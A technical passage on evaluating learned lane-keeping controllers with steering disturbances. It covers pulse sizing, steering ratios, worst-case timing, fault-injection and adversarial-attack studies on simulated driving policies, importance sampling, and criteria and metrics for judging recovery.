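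Well before the tyres reach their limit, many cars turn less than the kinematic model predicts. The rule, NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), calls this understeer and defines it as a yaw rate below the one that the steering geometry alone would give. The usual formula for a steady turn is

yaw rate = v · δ / (L · (1 + v²/v_c²))

where v_c is the car's characteristic speed, at which it turns half as fast as a car without tyre slip. If v_c is 100 km/h, the bottom row of the table changes to a heading error of 1.5 degrees, a shift of 0.11 m and about one second to the line. The top row changes by only 4%. Such a car would also respond to 2 degrees at 100 km/h with about 5 m/s² rather than 10, so it could follow a disturbance that the simple model rules out.

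The steady-turn formula only approximates the effect of a short pulse, because a car's rotation takes time to build up. As long as tyre force stays proportional to slip, the rotation takes just as long to die away, so the heading change is delayed but its final size stays the same.

A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a sideways acceleration and measuring the steering angle that produces it. The current edition of the ISO standard, ISO (2011), uses this method. Testers find the angle by driving the car in a steady circle at the test speed. The standard acceleration is 4 m/s², with 2 and 6 m/s² as options, and the standard speed is now 100 km/h. The measured angle already includes the effects of understeer, axle distance and steering ratio.

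The method also makes it easier to compare speeds. A rectangular pulse leaves the car drifting sideways at roughly a · D, where a is the sideways acceleration and D is the pulse's duration. A triangular pulse with the same peak and duration produces half that drift. A triangle of 0.4 seconds and 4 m/s² therefore produces a drift of 0.8 m/s at any speed, and the car in the example would reach the line about 0.9 seconds after the pulse. Keeping the acceleration fixed is better for testing whether the policy itself gets worse at higher speeds. A fixed wheel angle suits a fault that turns the wheels equally far at any speed, but it makes the test much harder as the car goes faster.

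### Steering-wheel angle and road-wheel angle

In most cars, the steering wheel turns many degrees for each degree at the road wheels. With a ratio of 15 to 1, a disturbance of 30 degrees at the steering wheel turns the road wheels by only 2 degrees. Test reports do not always make clear which angle was used. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues, 2024) describes overriding an imitation-learned driver for 300 milliseconds with a "30° steering command", but does not specify whether the angle is at the steering wheel or the road wheels. Some simulators measure steering on a scale from −1 to 1, so the intensity of 0.15 that Codevilla and colleagues used has no unit, and its equivalent in degrees depends on how far the simulated car's wheels can turn.

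*Encoding Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Autonomous Driving in Multi-lane Scenarios* (2021) describes tests of a reinforcement-learned policy on a physical car, in which a person disturbed the policy by turning the steering wheel. In one case, the person turned the wheel right to about 35 degrees during a lane change to the left, and the policy completed the lane change after regaining control. If the steering ratio was 15 to 1, this would be a little over 2 degrees at the road wheels.

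A single steering ratio is only approximate, however. In its standard for checking simulations against physical tests, ISO (2021) recommends calculating the road-wheel angle from the geometry of the steering linkage and how much it flexes under load. It also warns that a steering robot without enough torque may not reach the intended angle. The US stability-control rule requires a steering machine that can supply 40 to 60 newton-metres while turning the steering wheel at up to 1,200 degrees per second. The measured angle is the one to report, whatever device applies the disturbance.

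### Why the size should increase until every controller fails

A test with one disturbance size can easily fail to separate controllers, because they all recover if it is too small and none do if it is too large. A size in between can also mislead. When Glossop and colleagues applied step disturbances to the cart-pole, a policy trained with the SAC method scored slightly higher than the others at small sizes but failed quickly as the steps grew. Their range ran from sizes where most or all policies succeeded to sizes where all failed, and they would have missed this reversal without the upper part.

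Ilie and colleagues also used 294 starting states that were hard enough for every controller to fail on some of them. The Stanley controller, a conventional path-following formula, recovered from 38 states, and the best learned policy recovered from 109. Another learned policy recovered from fewer states than the best one but was slightly faster on those it could handle, so it might have come first on an easy test scored by time.

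With a linear controller and a linear car, a single small pulse would be enough, because a pulse twice as large would produce errors twice as large. ISO accepts this reasoning for some of its measurements, but only within the range where the car responds in proportion to the steering. A neural network may not respond proportionally even within that range. It could fail at 1.5 degrees and recover at 2, so it is worth testing a few more sizes after the first failure. Kieto recommends plotting the recovery rate against the size of the disturbance to show where the rate drops.

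The US stability-control rule increases the size of the steering input in fixed steps. Testers first turn the steering wheel slowly at 80 km/h to find the angle A that produces a sideways acceleration of 0.3 g (about 2.9 m/s²). They then steer one way and the other in a fixed pattern, starting with a peak of 1.5 A and adding 0.5 A in each run. The last run uses 6.5 A or 270 degrees, whichever is larger, up to a maximum of 300 degrees. If A is 30 degrees, there are 16 runs in each direction, with peaks from 45 to 270 degrees. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) includes the same two steering tests.

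Those tests impose the steering throughout, and the car has to pass at every size. A lane-keeping test can also use multiples of A to adapt the sizes to each car, but the multiples should be much smaller. The range should end at the size where the controllers fail rather than at a fixed angle.

At some size, failure stops being informative, because no controller could have kept the car in its lane. For a rectangular pulse, the largest lateral error is roughly

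a · D²/2 + a · D · t_r + (a · D)² / (2 · a_c)

where t_r is the delay before the correction takes effect and a_c the sideways acceleration that the correction can produce. The terms are the shift during the pulse, the drift during the delay and the distance needed to stop the drift. In the example at 100 km/h, with a_c at 5 m/s², the first and last terms come to 0.45 m, and the delay adds 1.5 m for every second. The car crosses the line if the delay exceeds about 0.27 seconds. Above roughly 1.5 degrees, it crosses the line even without any delay, so larger pulses at that speed and length cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

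The length can vary in the same way while the size stays fixed. For its robot tasks, *LeCompass* chose an override of 15 actions as the main test before trying other lengths, so the most flattering length could not be picked afterwards. It tested each length on the same 500 episodes and extended the time allowed for the task by the length of the override. Without this extension, a controller could fail after a long override because it had less time left.

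### Matching the size to a physical cause

A recovery limit of 1.2 degrees means little to readers who don't know whether real faults turn the wheels by 0.5 degrees or by 5. The cause being simulated should therefore determine the disturbance's shape and at least one of the sizes tested. If a network outputs one wildly wrong command, the disturbance is a rectangular override lasting one control cycle, and its size is whatever the downstream limits allow. A gradual drift, like the one Codevilla and colleagues imitated, needs a longer, triangular disturbance.

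If a motor turns without a command, the size and length of the disturbance depend on how fast the motor can turn the wheels and how long the car's monitoring takes to stop it. Suppose the motor turns the road wheels at 10 degrees per second and the monitoring stops it after 0.2 seconds. The wheels reach 2 degrees, and if they return at the same rate, the disturbance is a triangle 2 degrees high and 0.4 seconds long. Its area is a third larger than that of the pulse in the worked example. If the monitoring took twice as long, the height and length would both double, and the heading change would be four times as large.

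If the fault occurs before the steering limits are applied, those limits also cap the disturbance. Under the openpilot limits described earlier, a car needs 0.9 seconds to move 1 m sideways, an average acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². The 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h produces 5 m/s² in the simple model, so it is probably too strong to represent a fault in openpilot's network, but it could represent one in the steering motor.

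Some causes are easier to describe by what they do to the car. In *Parsimonious disturbance-aware minimum-time planning with parametric uncertainty*, the size came from an assumed spread of errors in the car's state. Each run drew a random change of state from that spread and applied the pulse that would produce it. For steering, a tester can rearrange the heading formula:

δ = heading change · L / (v · D)

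To turn the example car by 2 degrees in 0.3 seconds, the road wheels need an angle of about 0.65 degrees at 100 km/h and 3.2 degrees at 20 km/h. If recordings show how far ruts or faults turn real cars, the same calculation gives the pulse size that turns the example car equally far at any speed. Marking that size on the recovery curve shows how much margin each controller has beyond it.

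## Choosing when to disturb: fixed, random and worst-case timing

A recovery curve measured on a straight road does not show how well the controller recovers elsewhere. A pulse that leaves the car well inside its lane can send it across the line if it starts a few seconds later. A tester can start the pulse at a fixed point or at a random moment, or search for the moment when it does the most harm.

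### Why the moment matters

The worked example used an override of 1 degree for 0.3 seconds at 100 km/h, on a car that reaches the lane line when its lateral error is 0.85 m. Suppose that the wheels are straight for 0.2 seconds after the pulse, until the policy's correction takes effect, and that the correction can accelerate the car sideways at up to 5 m/s². The kinematic model then gives these rough estimates:

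| Situation when the pulse starts | Direction of the pulse | Largest lateral error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, car centred | Either | 0.75 m |
| Start of a right-hand bend with a radius of 400 m | Left | 1.75 m |
| Start of the same bend | Right | 0.30 m |
| Straight road, car 0.3 m right of centre and returning at 0.5 m/s | Left | 0.87 m |
| The same return to the centre | Right | 0.67 m |

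The car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, about 1.9 m/s², to follow the bend. During a pulse to the left, the lane curves right while the car goes left. Afterwards, the policy has only 3.1 of its 5 m/s² left for the correction, because following the bend uses the rest. A pulse to the right provides some of the steering that the bend requires.

In the last two rows, the pulse arrives while the car is already correcting back towards the centre. The pulse does more harm when it pushes the car the way it is already going, because the car then passes through the centre and just crosses the far line. A tester who only pushes the car further from the centre would miss this failure.

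Traffic beside the car changes the consequences even if the car's path stays the same. On the straight road, the car stays in its lane, stopping 0.10 m short of the line, but it would still hit a lorry in the next lane that was 0.15 m over that line.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar contrast with a reinforcement-learned driver in TORCS. Their software predicted how far the car would be from the road centre a few steps later, with and without a disturbance to the driver's observations. In one run, no disturbance at step 36 would make much difference, but one at step 64 could cause a large deviation by step 67.

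### Which question each kind of timing answers

Fixed timing lets testers compare controllers in the same situation. Tests are easy to repeat, and failures are easy to investigate. The trigger should be a place on the road or a state of the car rather than a set time, because controllers that drive at different speeds reach a bend at different times. But fixed timing covers only the situations the tester thought of. A reasonable minimum is to disturb the car on a straight, at the entry to a bend and while it is already correcting its steering, with pulses in both directions.

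Pulses at random times can be used to estimate a controller's average recovery rate over a route. The estimate needs many runs. With 100 pulses and a recovery rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. Random pulses are also poor at finding rare weaknesses. If 1% of the moments on a route are dangerous, 100 random pulses have a 37% chance of missing them all.

With searched timing, the tester looks for a moment when a disturbance makes the controller fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes this task from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that the controller is safe, because the search may be weak. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) notes that an adversary allowed only a few disturbances also has fewer chances to learn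 when to use them.

For a single pulse of fixed shape and size, a tester may be able to try every starting moment instead of using a search method. A one-minute route at 20 decisions a second has 1,200 possible starting moments, so testing both steering directions takes 2,400 runs. At 10 seconds each, the runs total less than seven hours of simulated driving. If the simulator repeats runs exactly, they give both the average recovery rate and the worst moment. Search methods become necessary when the pulse's size and length, the traffic and the kind of fault also vary.

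### Early comparisons of guided and random timing

Two fault-injection studies from 2018 and 2019 compared chosen moments with random ones. Neither tested a reinforcement-learned lane keeper.

Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018), in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, tested an early version of openpilot in simulation. They listed the situations in which accelerating, braking or steering would be unsafe, and used some of them as triggers for faults in the radar, camera and car-sensor data. They ran 5,640 experiments with these triggers and 5,640 with random ones.

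| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Planned injections | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults that took effect | 3,678 | 5,640 |
| Hazards | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazards per fault that took effect | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per planned injection | 23.3% | 29.0% |
| Hazards per steering-sensor fault that took effect | 31.1% | 38.5% |

Rubaiyat and colleagues concluded that guided timing was better. This is true for faults that took effect, but random timing produced more hazards from the same number of experiments because the guided trigger condition often did not occur. The comparison also does not separate the effect of timing from that of duration, because a guided fault lasted only while its trigger condition held and a random one lasted until the end of the run.

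Random timing did better for faults in the steering-angle sensor, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A plausible reason is that the triggers used the car's speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead and the relative speed of the two, which are weak indicators of when a steering error is dangerous. A guided lane-keeping test needs triggers such as lateral error, heading error and road curvature.

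Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022) used triggers of this kind in a later openpilot study, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*. They altered acceleration, braking and steering commands in CARLA, and treated steering towards a lane edge as dangerous only when the car was already close to that edge and above a set speed. Across all command types, 83.4% of the attacks caused hazards, and steering was the most vulnerable target. The car also crossed lane lines in runs without faults, so a test like this needs undisturbed runs for comparison.

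The 2019 study used a statistical model to choose the moments. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested complete driving systems from Nvidia and Baidu, and applied their selection method to Baidu's Apollo. They first recorded a run without faults. For each moment, a Bayesian network, which is a model of how variables affect each other's probabilities, predicted the car's motion just after each possible fault. They then calculated

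safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

both along the road and sideways, with the lane boundaries counted as obstacles. The method selected a fault if the margin was positive without it and zero or negative with it. Finally, they ran the selected faults in the simulator to check the predictions.

The method selected 561 faults in under four hours, whereas trying every fault in every frame would have taken 615 days for each of the three driving scenarios. Of the selected faults, 460 (82%) caused hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 camera frames (less than 1%). One scenario had no critical moments because no other vehicle was close enough. In another, lane-marking and steering faults became critical in turns where Apollo had no vehicle ahead to follow.

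By contrast, 5,000 random injections caused no hazards. Better timing cannot explain all of this gap, because the two sets contained different faults. The random set included bit errors in the graphics processor, and only about 2% of those altered a driving command. If Jha and colleagues had picked 5,000 faults at random from the list their method searched, about eight should have caused hazards.

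The study also provides little evidence about lane keeping. Only 5% of the hazards were lane violations, and the rest were collisions with pedestrians. Each selected fault lasted one frame, about 0.13 seconds, which is often too short to move a car out of its lane. In separate, randomly timed tests of individual outputs, corrupting the steering angle took Apollo outside the range of its undisturbed runs in 46% of simulations, more often than corrupting any other output did.

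### A few well-timed disturbances

Researchers who study attacks on reinforcement-learned policies often give the adversary a budget that limits how many steps it may disturb or the total size of its disturbances. If a few disturbances do nearly as much harm as constant ones, the policy's weaknesses are concentrated in a few moments.

In *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) disturbed actions directly in simulated landing and walking tasks. One adversary had the same limit at every step. The other had the same total budget but could look ahead and distribute it unevenly across steps. With the smallest budget over five steps, only the second adversary noticeably reduced the score of a spacecraft-landing policy. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew, because a large enough disturbance does harm at almost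 any time. So in a lane-keeping test, timing matters most for pulses near the limit of what the controller can handle.

*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) tested driving policies that controlled only the car's acceleration during a left turn across traffic. A learned adversary altered the policies' observations. One policy collided in 10% of undisturbed runs, but in 96% when the adversary disturbed an average of 2.5 steps in runs of at most 30. An adversary that disturbed every step raised the collision rate to 98%, while one that tried to make the policy act randomly at every step raised it to only 46%. The learned adversary chose which action to induce as well as when, so these figures don't isolate the effect of timing.

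Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, come closer to lane keeping with reinforcement-learned drivers that controlled both steering and throttle in CARLA. They disturbed the drivers by replacing current observations with ones from ten steps earlier, in up to 30 of 50 steps. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had these collision rates:

| Timing of the delayed observations | Collision rate |
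|---|---|
| No delays | 6.8% |
| Random, either camera or numerical data | 4.0% |
| Random, camera and numerical data together | 12.0% |
| Learned, either camera or numerical data | 35.6% |

The learned adversary caused many more collisions than the second row shows, with fewer disturbed steps (about 24 per run against nearly 30), although it also chose which data to delay. The delays would seem harmless from the second row alone. Two other policies collided in about 18% of runs under learned timing and 4 to 7% under random timing. One of them collided in 32.2% of runs when a different learned adversary altered the content of its observations. A policy that withstands one kind of disturbance at its worst moment may therefore still fail under another.

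### The objection that altering actions is unrealistic

Fan and colleagues also tested an adversary that replaced the policy's actions directly. They call this unrealistic in most practical cases because an attacker would need deeper access to the car's systems. Falsifying what a sensor detects may not require any access to the control software. On this view, a test that overrides the steering exaggerates the danger.

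They reply that direct control is useful as an ideal case, since every attempt produces exactly the action the adversary wants. A false observation can move the car only by changing the policy's command, and an override can issue that same command directly. For a policy without memory, the worst override over a given set of steps is therefore at least as harmful as the worst false observation over the same steps, so a car that recovers from the override should also recover from the false observation.

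The argument holds only for the worst override, which a learned adversary may not find. Fan and colleagues found that replacing actions caused collisions in 94 to 100% of runs at the standard traffic density. For two of the four policies the rate was 94%, while false observations at every step caused collisions in 100% of runs. The measured rate for replaced actions is therefore only an approximate bound on the rate for false observations, and it applies only to the number of steps tested. A policy with memory can also keep acting on false observations after they end.

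The objection matters less than it seems for most lane-keeping tests, because a steering motor can fail without anyone having privileged access, and an override is a fair model of that failure. The objection is stronger when a tester presents the result as the likelihood of a successful cyberattack.

### Training for critical moments

In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) used well-timed disturbances both to test a policy and to make it more robust through training. The disturbances altered the policy's observations, not its actions. The policy again controlled only acceleration during a simulated left turn, so the results are not direct evidence about steering.

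Wei and colleagues trained an adversary that could disturb at most 5 of the 30 steps in a run and received a reward only for causing a collision. The driving policy received a reward for speed and a penalty for collisions. Disturbed steps were rare, so the researchers stored them separately and used them for half of each training batch. They also penalised the policy if a disturbance changed its choice of action too much. The adversary and the policy trained in turns, which gave the policy new attacks to learn from.

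The table gives collision rates against the limited adversary. The best rival is whichever of six other policies collided least at that size.

| Size of the change to the observations | Policy of Wei and colleagues | Best rival | Standard PPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 90.0% |

The PPO policy never collided in undisturbed runs but collided in more than 80% of runs with at most five small disturbances. The new policy was far more robust, but it still collided in more than a third of runs at the largest disturbance size. It was also slower, averaging 11.0 m/s in undisturbed traffic against 13.0 m/s for PPO. Some of its advantage may therefore come from generally driving more cautiously, which would not help a lane keeper that has to hold a set speed.

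Wei and colleagues also trained a version against disturbances at every step. When they tested both versions with constant disturbances, the one trained on sparse disturbances collided less but completed slightly fewer turns. Some of its runs must have ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn, so the collision rate alone overstates how well it performed.

### Why a searched failure rate is not a road failure rate

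In Jha and colleagues' study, 82% of the selected faults caused hazards. The method selected these faults from 295,200 combinations of fault and moment, and the 460 that caused hazards are 0.16% of that total. The 82% measures how well the method picks dangerous faults. The 0.16% isn't a road failure rate either, because real faults don't occur equally often in every form and at every moment.

A tester can correct for the choice of moments if the search records how likely it was to pick each one. The method is called importance sampling:

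estimated failure rate = average of [f · p / q] over all the pulses

where f is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not, p is the probability of the moment in ordinary driving, and q is the probability that the search picked it. Suppose that bend entries make up 2% of driving time, but a search puts half its pulses there. If the controller fails after 40% of pulses at bend entries and 1% elsewhere, the search records a failure rate of 20.5%. The corrected rate is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.8%.

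The correction works only if the search has some chance of picking every moment at which the controller could fail. Many searches don't. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that such searches often settle on one failure, for example the likeliest or the worst, and miss the rest. If a search has found only one bend where the controller fails, weighting its results can't show how the car behaves on bends it left unexplored.

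The corrected 1.8% is also a rate per pulse. To estimate failures per hour of driving, a tester must multiply it by the number of such disturbances per hour, which has to come from records of real faults and road conditions.

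## Deciding whether the car recovered, and how well

A failure rate depends on the recovery criterion, the rule that separates recoveries from failures. If one tester stops the run when the car is back near the lane centre and another waits to see whether it stays there, they can report different rates for the same policy and pulses. Testers should choose this criterion, like the pulse length, before the first run.

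### Building a recovery criterion

The recovery criterion starts with limits on the car's errors. The lateral limit has to be wider than the car's ordinary wandering, or the car will fail the test even without a disturbance. *BLIP-FusePPO* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learned lane keeper whose lateral position in simulation had a standard deviation of 0.055 m. A limit of 0.3 m, more than five times that, would be wide enough for that policy.

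A fixed heading limit becomes more lenient as the car goes faster. A 5-degree heading error moves a car sideways at 0.7 m/s when it is travelling at 8 m/s, but at 2.4 m/s at 100 km/h. In the worked example, if the car were 0.5 m off-centre and pointing outwards at 5 degrees, a front corner would reach the lane line in less than 0.1 seconds at 100 km/h. Limiting the sideways speed instead avoids this problem. A limit of 0.3 m/s allows a heading error of about 0.6 degrees at 100 km/h.

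The next part is a hold time, during which the car must stay inside the limits without a break. The 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h shows why. When it ends, the car is 0.22 m off-centre with a heading error of 3.1 degrees. It already satisfies limits of 0.5 m and 5 degrees, although it is heading for the lane line at 1.5 m/s. A car swinging from side to side also passes through the centre on every swing. It crosses the permitted band in

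crossing time = 2 · lateral limit / sideways speed

With limits of 0.3 m to either side and 0.3 m/s of sideways speed, a car drifting steadily at 0.3 m/s takes 2 seconds to cross the 0.6 m band, and a faster car takes less. A hold time of at least 2 seconds is therefore sensible.

A deadline excludes cars that return too slowly. The rule should specify when the clock starts and whether the hold must finish before the deadline. For an override, the natural start is the end of the pulse, because the policy can't steer the car before then. A policy trained on a reward like the one in the MathWorks tutorial may return gently by design, and a one-second deadline would fail it for being slow even if the return was safe.

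Some events should fail the run whatever happens later. Lane departure is the main one, and testers should check it at the corners of the car rather than at its middle:

distance of front corner from lane centre = lateral error + (width / 2) · cos(heading error) + (length / 2) · sin(heading error)

Here the tester measures the lateral error at the middle of the car and treats both the lateral and heading errors as positive towards the nearer line. If the example car is 4.5 m long and points 3.1 degrees towards the line, it touches the line at a lateral error of 0.73 m instead of 0.85 m.

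Collisions and spins are failures too. If the policy controls the brakes, the rule also needs a minimum speed, because a car that stops in its lane meets any limit on lateral error and sideways speed. An earlier study cited by Ilie and colleagues counted a simulated run as safely completed when the car came to a stop. That criterion makes sense after the rear-end collision the study simulated, but not for a lane keeper on a motorway.

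For the worked example at 100 km/h, a complete criterion could be:

- The lateral error is below 0.3 m and the sideways speed below 0.3 m/s.
- Both stay there for 2 seconds without a break, starting no later than 5 seconds after the pulse ends.
- From the start of the pulse until 10 seconds after its end, no part of the car crosses a lane line, the car hits nothing and its speed stays within 10% of the set speed.

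### Checking the criterion without a controller

A useful check is to apply the criterion to a car that makes no correction. After the 1-degree pulse at 20 km/h, such a car drifts sideways at 0.06 m/s. Five seconds later it is 0.3 m off-centre with a heading error of 0.6 degrees, so it would pass a test with limits of 0.5 m and 5 degrees.

*Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) describes a robot-arm benchmark in which 5 of 200 starting scenes counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. The researchers removed those scenes for every policy and watched the recording of each remaining success to check it.

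A car can look stable simply because it hardly responded to the steering. To rule this out, Transport Canada's stability-control standard requires the car to move at least 1.83 m sideways (1.52 m for vehicles over 3,500 kg) within 1.07 seconds of the start of the larger steering inputs. A lane-keeping test can similarly accept a pulse only if it changes the heading of an uncorrected car by a stated amount.

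### Published criteria

No criterion for recovery has become standard for learned driving controllers. The table compares three criteria that have been proposed or used for these controllers with the official criterion for stability control.

| Source | System | Limits | Hold time | The run fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kieto | Imitation-learned driver, simulated offset starts | Lateral error under 0.5 m, heading error under 5° | 1 s | The car collides or does not recover within 5 s |
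| Lee and Kong | Driver trained by imitation and reinforcement, simulated skids | Sideslip under 1° | 100 time steps (5 s) | The car leaves the road, hits an obstacle or exceeds 37° of sideslip |
| Ilie and colleagues | Reinforcement-learned policy, simulated loss of control | Seven limits, listed below | None | The lateral error exceeds 1.1 m, or the car does not recover within 2,048 steps or 46 m |
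| Transport Canada | Road cars with stability control | Yaw rate at most 35% of its peak after 1 s and 20% after 1.75 s | None | The yaw rate exceeds either limit |

Kieto proposed the first rule in September 2026 but did not run the test. It is the closest of the four to what a lane-keeping test needs, because it covers both position and heading. Its wording does not make clear whether a car passes if it first meets the limits after 4.5 seconds, since the one-second hold would end after the deadline. The rule also does not treat leaving the lane as a failure. That is unavoidable for starts up to 3 m off-centre, but in a pulse test a car could enter the next lane, come back and count as recovered.

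The rule that sideslip must stay within 1 degree for 100 time steps comes from *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (Lee and Kong, 2025). Its test used a virtual kick plate to throw the rear of a car sideways on a slippery road, with obstacles 30 to 70 m ahead. Sideslip is a good measure of whether the skid has ended, and five seconds is long enough to detect a second skid. The rule ignores the car's position in the lane. That was reasonable in this test because the car often had to leave its lane to avoid an obstacle. In a lane-keeping test, however, a car could satisfy the rule while driving steadily along the wrong lane. At low speed, a 1-degree steering pulse produces only about half a degree of sideslip at the middle of the car, so the car would never exceed the limit.

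Ilie and colleagues objected in October 2026 that earlier studies had each defined recovery differently and by trial and error. They based their own definition on the phase plane, a graph of sideslip against yaw rate. With the wheels straight, the car has one stable equilibrium on this graph, where both values are zero and the car drives straight ahead. Other equilibria correspond to sustained drifts, which a driver has to hold actively. A recovered car is one close to the stable equilibrium that also meets limits on its steering, its rates of change and its place in the lane:

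| Quantity | Largest value allowed |
|---|---|
| Steering angle | 10° |
| Sideslip | 4° |
| Yaw rate | 10° per second |
| Rate of change of sideslip | 7 rad/s (about 400° per second) |
| Rate of change of yaw rate | 17.5 rad/s² (about 1,000° per second, per second) |
| Heading error | 5° |
| Lateral error | 1.1 m (half the lane width) |

The limits on rates of change are meant to replace a hold time. When a car's rotation switches from left to right, its yaw rate is zero for an instant but changing fast. A limit on that change can rule out such a moment, so Ilie and colleagues count a single time step inside all seven limits as a recovery.

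These two limits are very loose, because each is the limit on the quantity itself divided by the time step of 0.01 seconds. A car whose yaw rate is zero but rising at half the permitted rate counts as recovered, although it would reach the yaw-rate limit 0.02 seconds later. In the physical tests, the software stopped the car as soon as it met the definition, so we cannot tell from the recordings whether it would have stayed recovered. Requiring the car to stay recovered for a short time would have been a simpler and stronger check.

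The lateral limit is also the limit for lane departure, so a car can count as recovered with its middle almost on the lane line. This suits a system that rescues a skidding car and then hands it back to an ordinary controller, but a lane keeper has to bring the car back to the centre of the lane itself. The phase plane shows which quantities to limit but not what the limits should be, and Ilie and colleagues describe those values as design choices.

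### One run under two criteria

Suppose that a policy corrects too strongly after the 1-degree pulse at 100 km/h, and the car then weaves around the centre. Positive errors are to the left:

| Seconds after the pulse | Lateral error |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.22 m |
| 0.5 | +0.75 m |
| 1.0 | +0.45 m |
| 1.5 | 0 m |
| 2.5 | −0.45 m |
| 3.5 | 0 m |
| 4.5 | +0.45 m |
| 5.5 | 0 m |
| 6.5 | −0.45 m |

This run counts as a recovery under Kieto's criterion. The car comes within 0.5 m of the centre just before 1.0 second and stays there, and at this speed its heading error never reaches 5 degrees. A tester who stops the run after the one-second hold would miss the weaving that follows.

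The run fails the criterion above. The car stays within 0.3 m of the centre for only about 0.9 seconds at a time, and it crosses the centre at about 0.7 m/s, more than twice the permitted sideways speed. It never leaves its lane, so a tester who cares only about lane departures could reasonably prefer the first result, though a passenger would probably prefer the second.

### Measuring the quality of a recovery

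Several numbers describe how the car recovered, and each one leaves something out:

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Peak lateral error | Largest lateral error after the pulse starts | How long the car stayed far from the centre, and whether it later weaved |
| Time to recover | Time from the end of the pulse to the start of the successful hold | How close the car came to the line, and every run that failed |
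| Overshoot | Largest lateral error on the opposite side after the car first crosses the centre | A car that never gets back to the centre, which scores zero |
| Steering effort | Sum of all changes in wheel angle, ignoring their direction | A policy that does nothing, which also scores zero |
| Recovery rate | Share of disturbed runs that meet the criterion | How narrowly runs passed, and how hard the disturbances were |

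In the invented run, the peak lateral error is 0.75 m and the overshoot is 0.45 m. The car recovers in about 1 second under Kieto's criterion but has no recovery time under the other. If the pulse overrides the controller, 0.22 m of the peak error is the same for every controller.

Steering effort matters most in simulation, where a policy may steer in ways that no physical car could. When Lee and Kong let a policy choose the steering-wheel angle directly, it learned to turn the wheel at up to 18,000 degrees per second, which at 20 decisions a second is full lock to full lock in a single step. They then had the policy command the wheel's turning speed instead and capped it at 700 degrees per second. A recovery rate measured without the cap would not have applied to a real car.

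The recovery rate also depends heavily on which runs the tester includes. Ilie and colleagues widened their range of starting states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. They note that a recovery rate over such a range is useful only for comparing controllers. Lee and Kong's policy succeeded in 409 of 500 runs, or 81.8%. They judged that obstacles had completely blocked the car's path in 87 of the 91 failures. Excluding those runs raises the rate to 99.0%. Both figures are informative, but the second depends on a judgement about failed runs. To compare controllers fairly, a tester should decide which runs are impossible without looking at the results, then exclude the same runs for every controller.

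### Recovery times that leave out the failures

A failed run has no recovery time, so testers usually average over the recovered runs. This favours a controller that fails the hard cases, because its slowest runs drop out of the average. Suppose two controllers face the same ten pulses:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy pulses | Recovers in 1.0 s each | Recovers in 1.3 s each |
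| Four hard pulses | Recovers in 3.0 s each | Fails all four |
| Average over recovered runs | 1.8 s | 1.3 s |
| Average over pulses both recovered from | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |

B looks faster in the third row even though A did better on every pulse. The last row avoids this bias because it includes only the pulses from which both controllers recovered.

Ilie and colleagues explain this bias and saw it in their own results. In one of their physical tests, a conventional controller had a median recovery time of 0.455 seconds, compared with 0.720 seconds for the learned policy, but the conventional controller recovered in only 4 of 30 runs, while the learned policy recovered in 28 of 29. In simulation, they therefore also compared times on only the states from which the conventional controller had recovered. One learned policy was 0.29 seconds faster than another when each was timed over all its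 recoveries, but the two were practically equal on these states.

Matching runs like this works well in a simulator, where both controllers can start from exactly the same state. It is harder on a physical car, because the same recorded commands produce a slightly different starting state each time. Matching also leaves out the hard cases, so the recovery rate has to be reported with the matched comparison. Another option is to rank every failure as slower than every recovery and report the median over all runs. In the example, that gives 1.0 second for A and 1.3 seconds for B.

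### Averages that bury a departure

Many lane-keeping studies score the whole drive. Aghdasian and colleagues used the root mean square and standard deviation of the lateral error, measured on 50 random routes in CARLA. *BLIP-FusePPO* used the same two measures, averaged over 100 drives. These measures summarize ordinary lane keeping reasonably well, but a brief and dangerous error barely changes them.

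Suppose a car drives for one minute with a lateral error of 0.05 m, except for one second at 1 m, when it is partly in the next lane. Its root-mean-square error is

√((59 · 0.05² + 1 · 1²) / 60) ≈ 0.14 m

A car that stays 0.15 m off-centre for the whole minute scores slightly worse, although it never comes near the line. If the drives last ten minutes, the first car's error falls to 0.06 m. The standard deviation has a different weakness. It measures spread around the car's own average position, so a car that drives steadily along the lane line has a standard deviation of zero.

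Average reward can be an even worse measure of recovery if leaving the lane ends the episode, because a car that leaves can score higher than one that stays. In the MathWorks setup, a car that drifts straight out of its lane at 1 m/s is penalised for ten steps and finishes with about −90, counting only position and sideways speed. A car that stays in its lane for the full 15 seconds, parallel to the centre line but 0.3 m away from it, finishes with −135.

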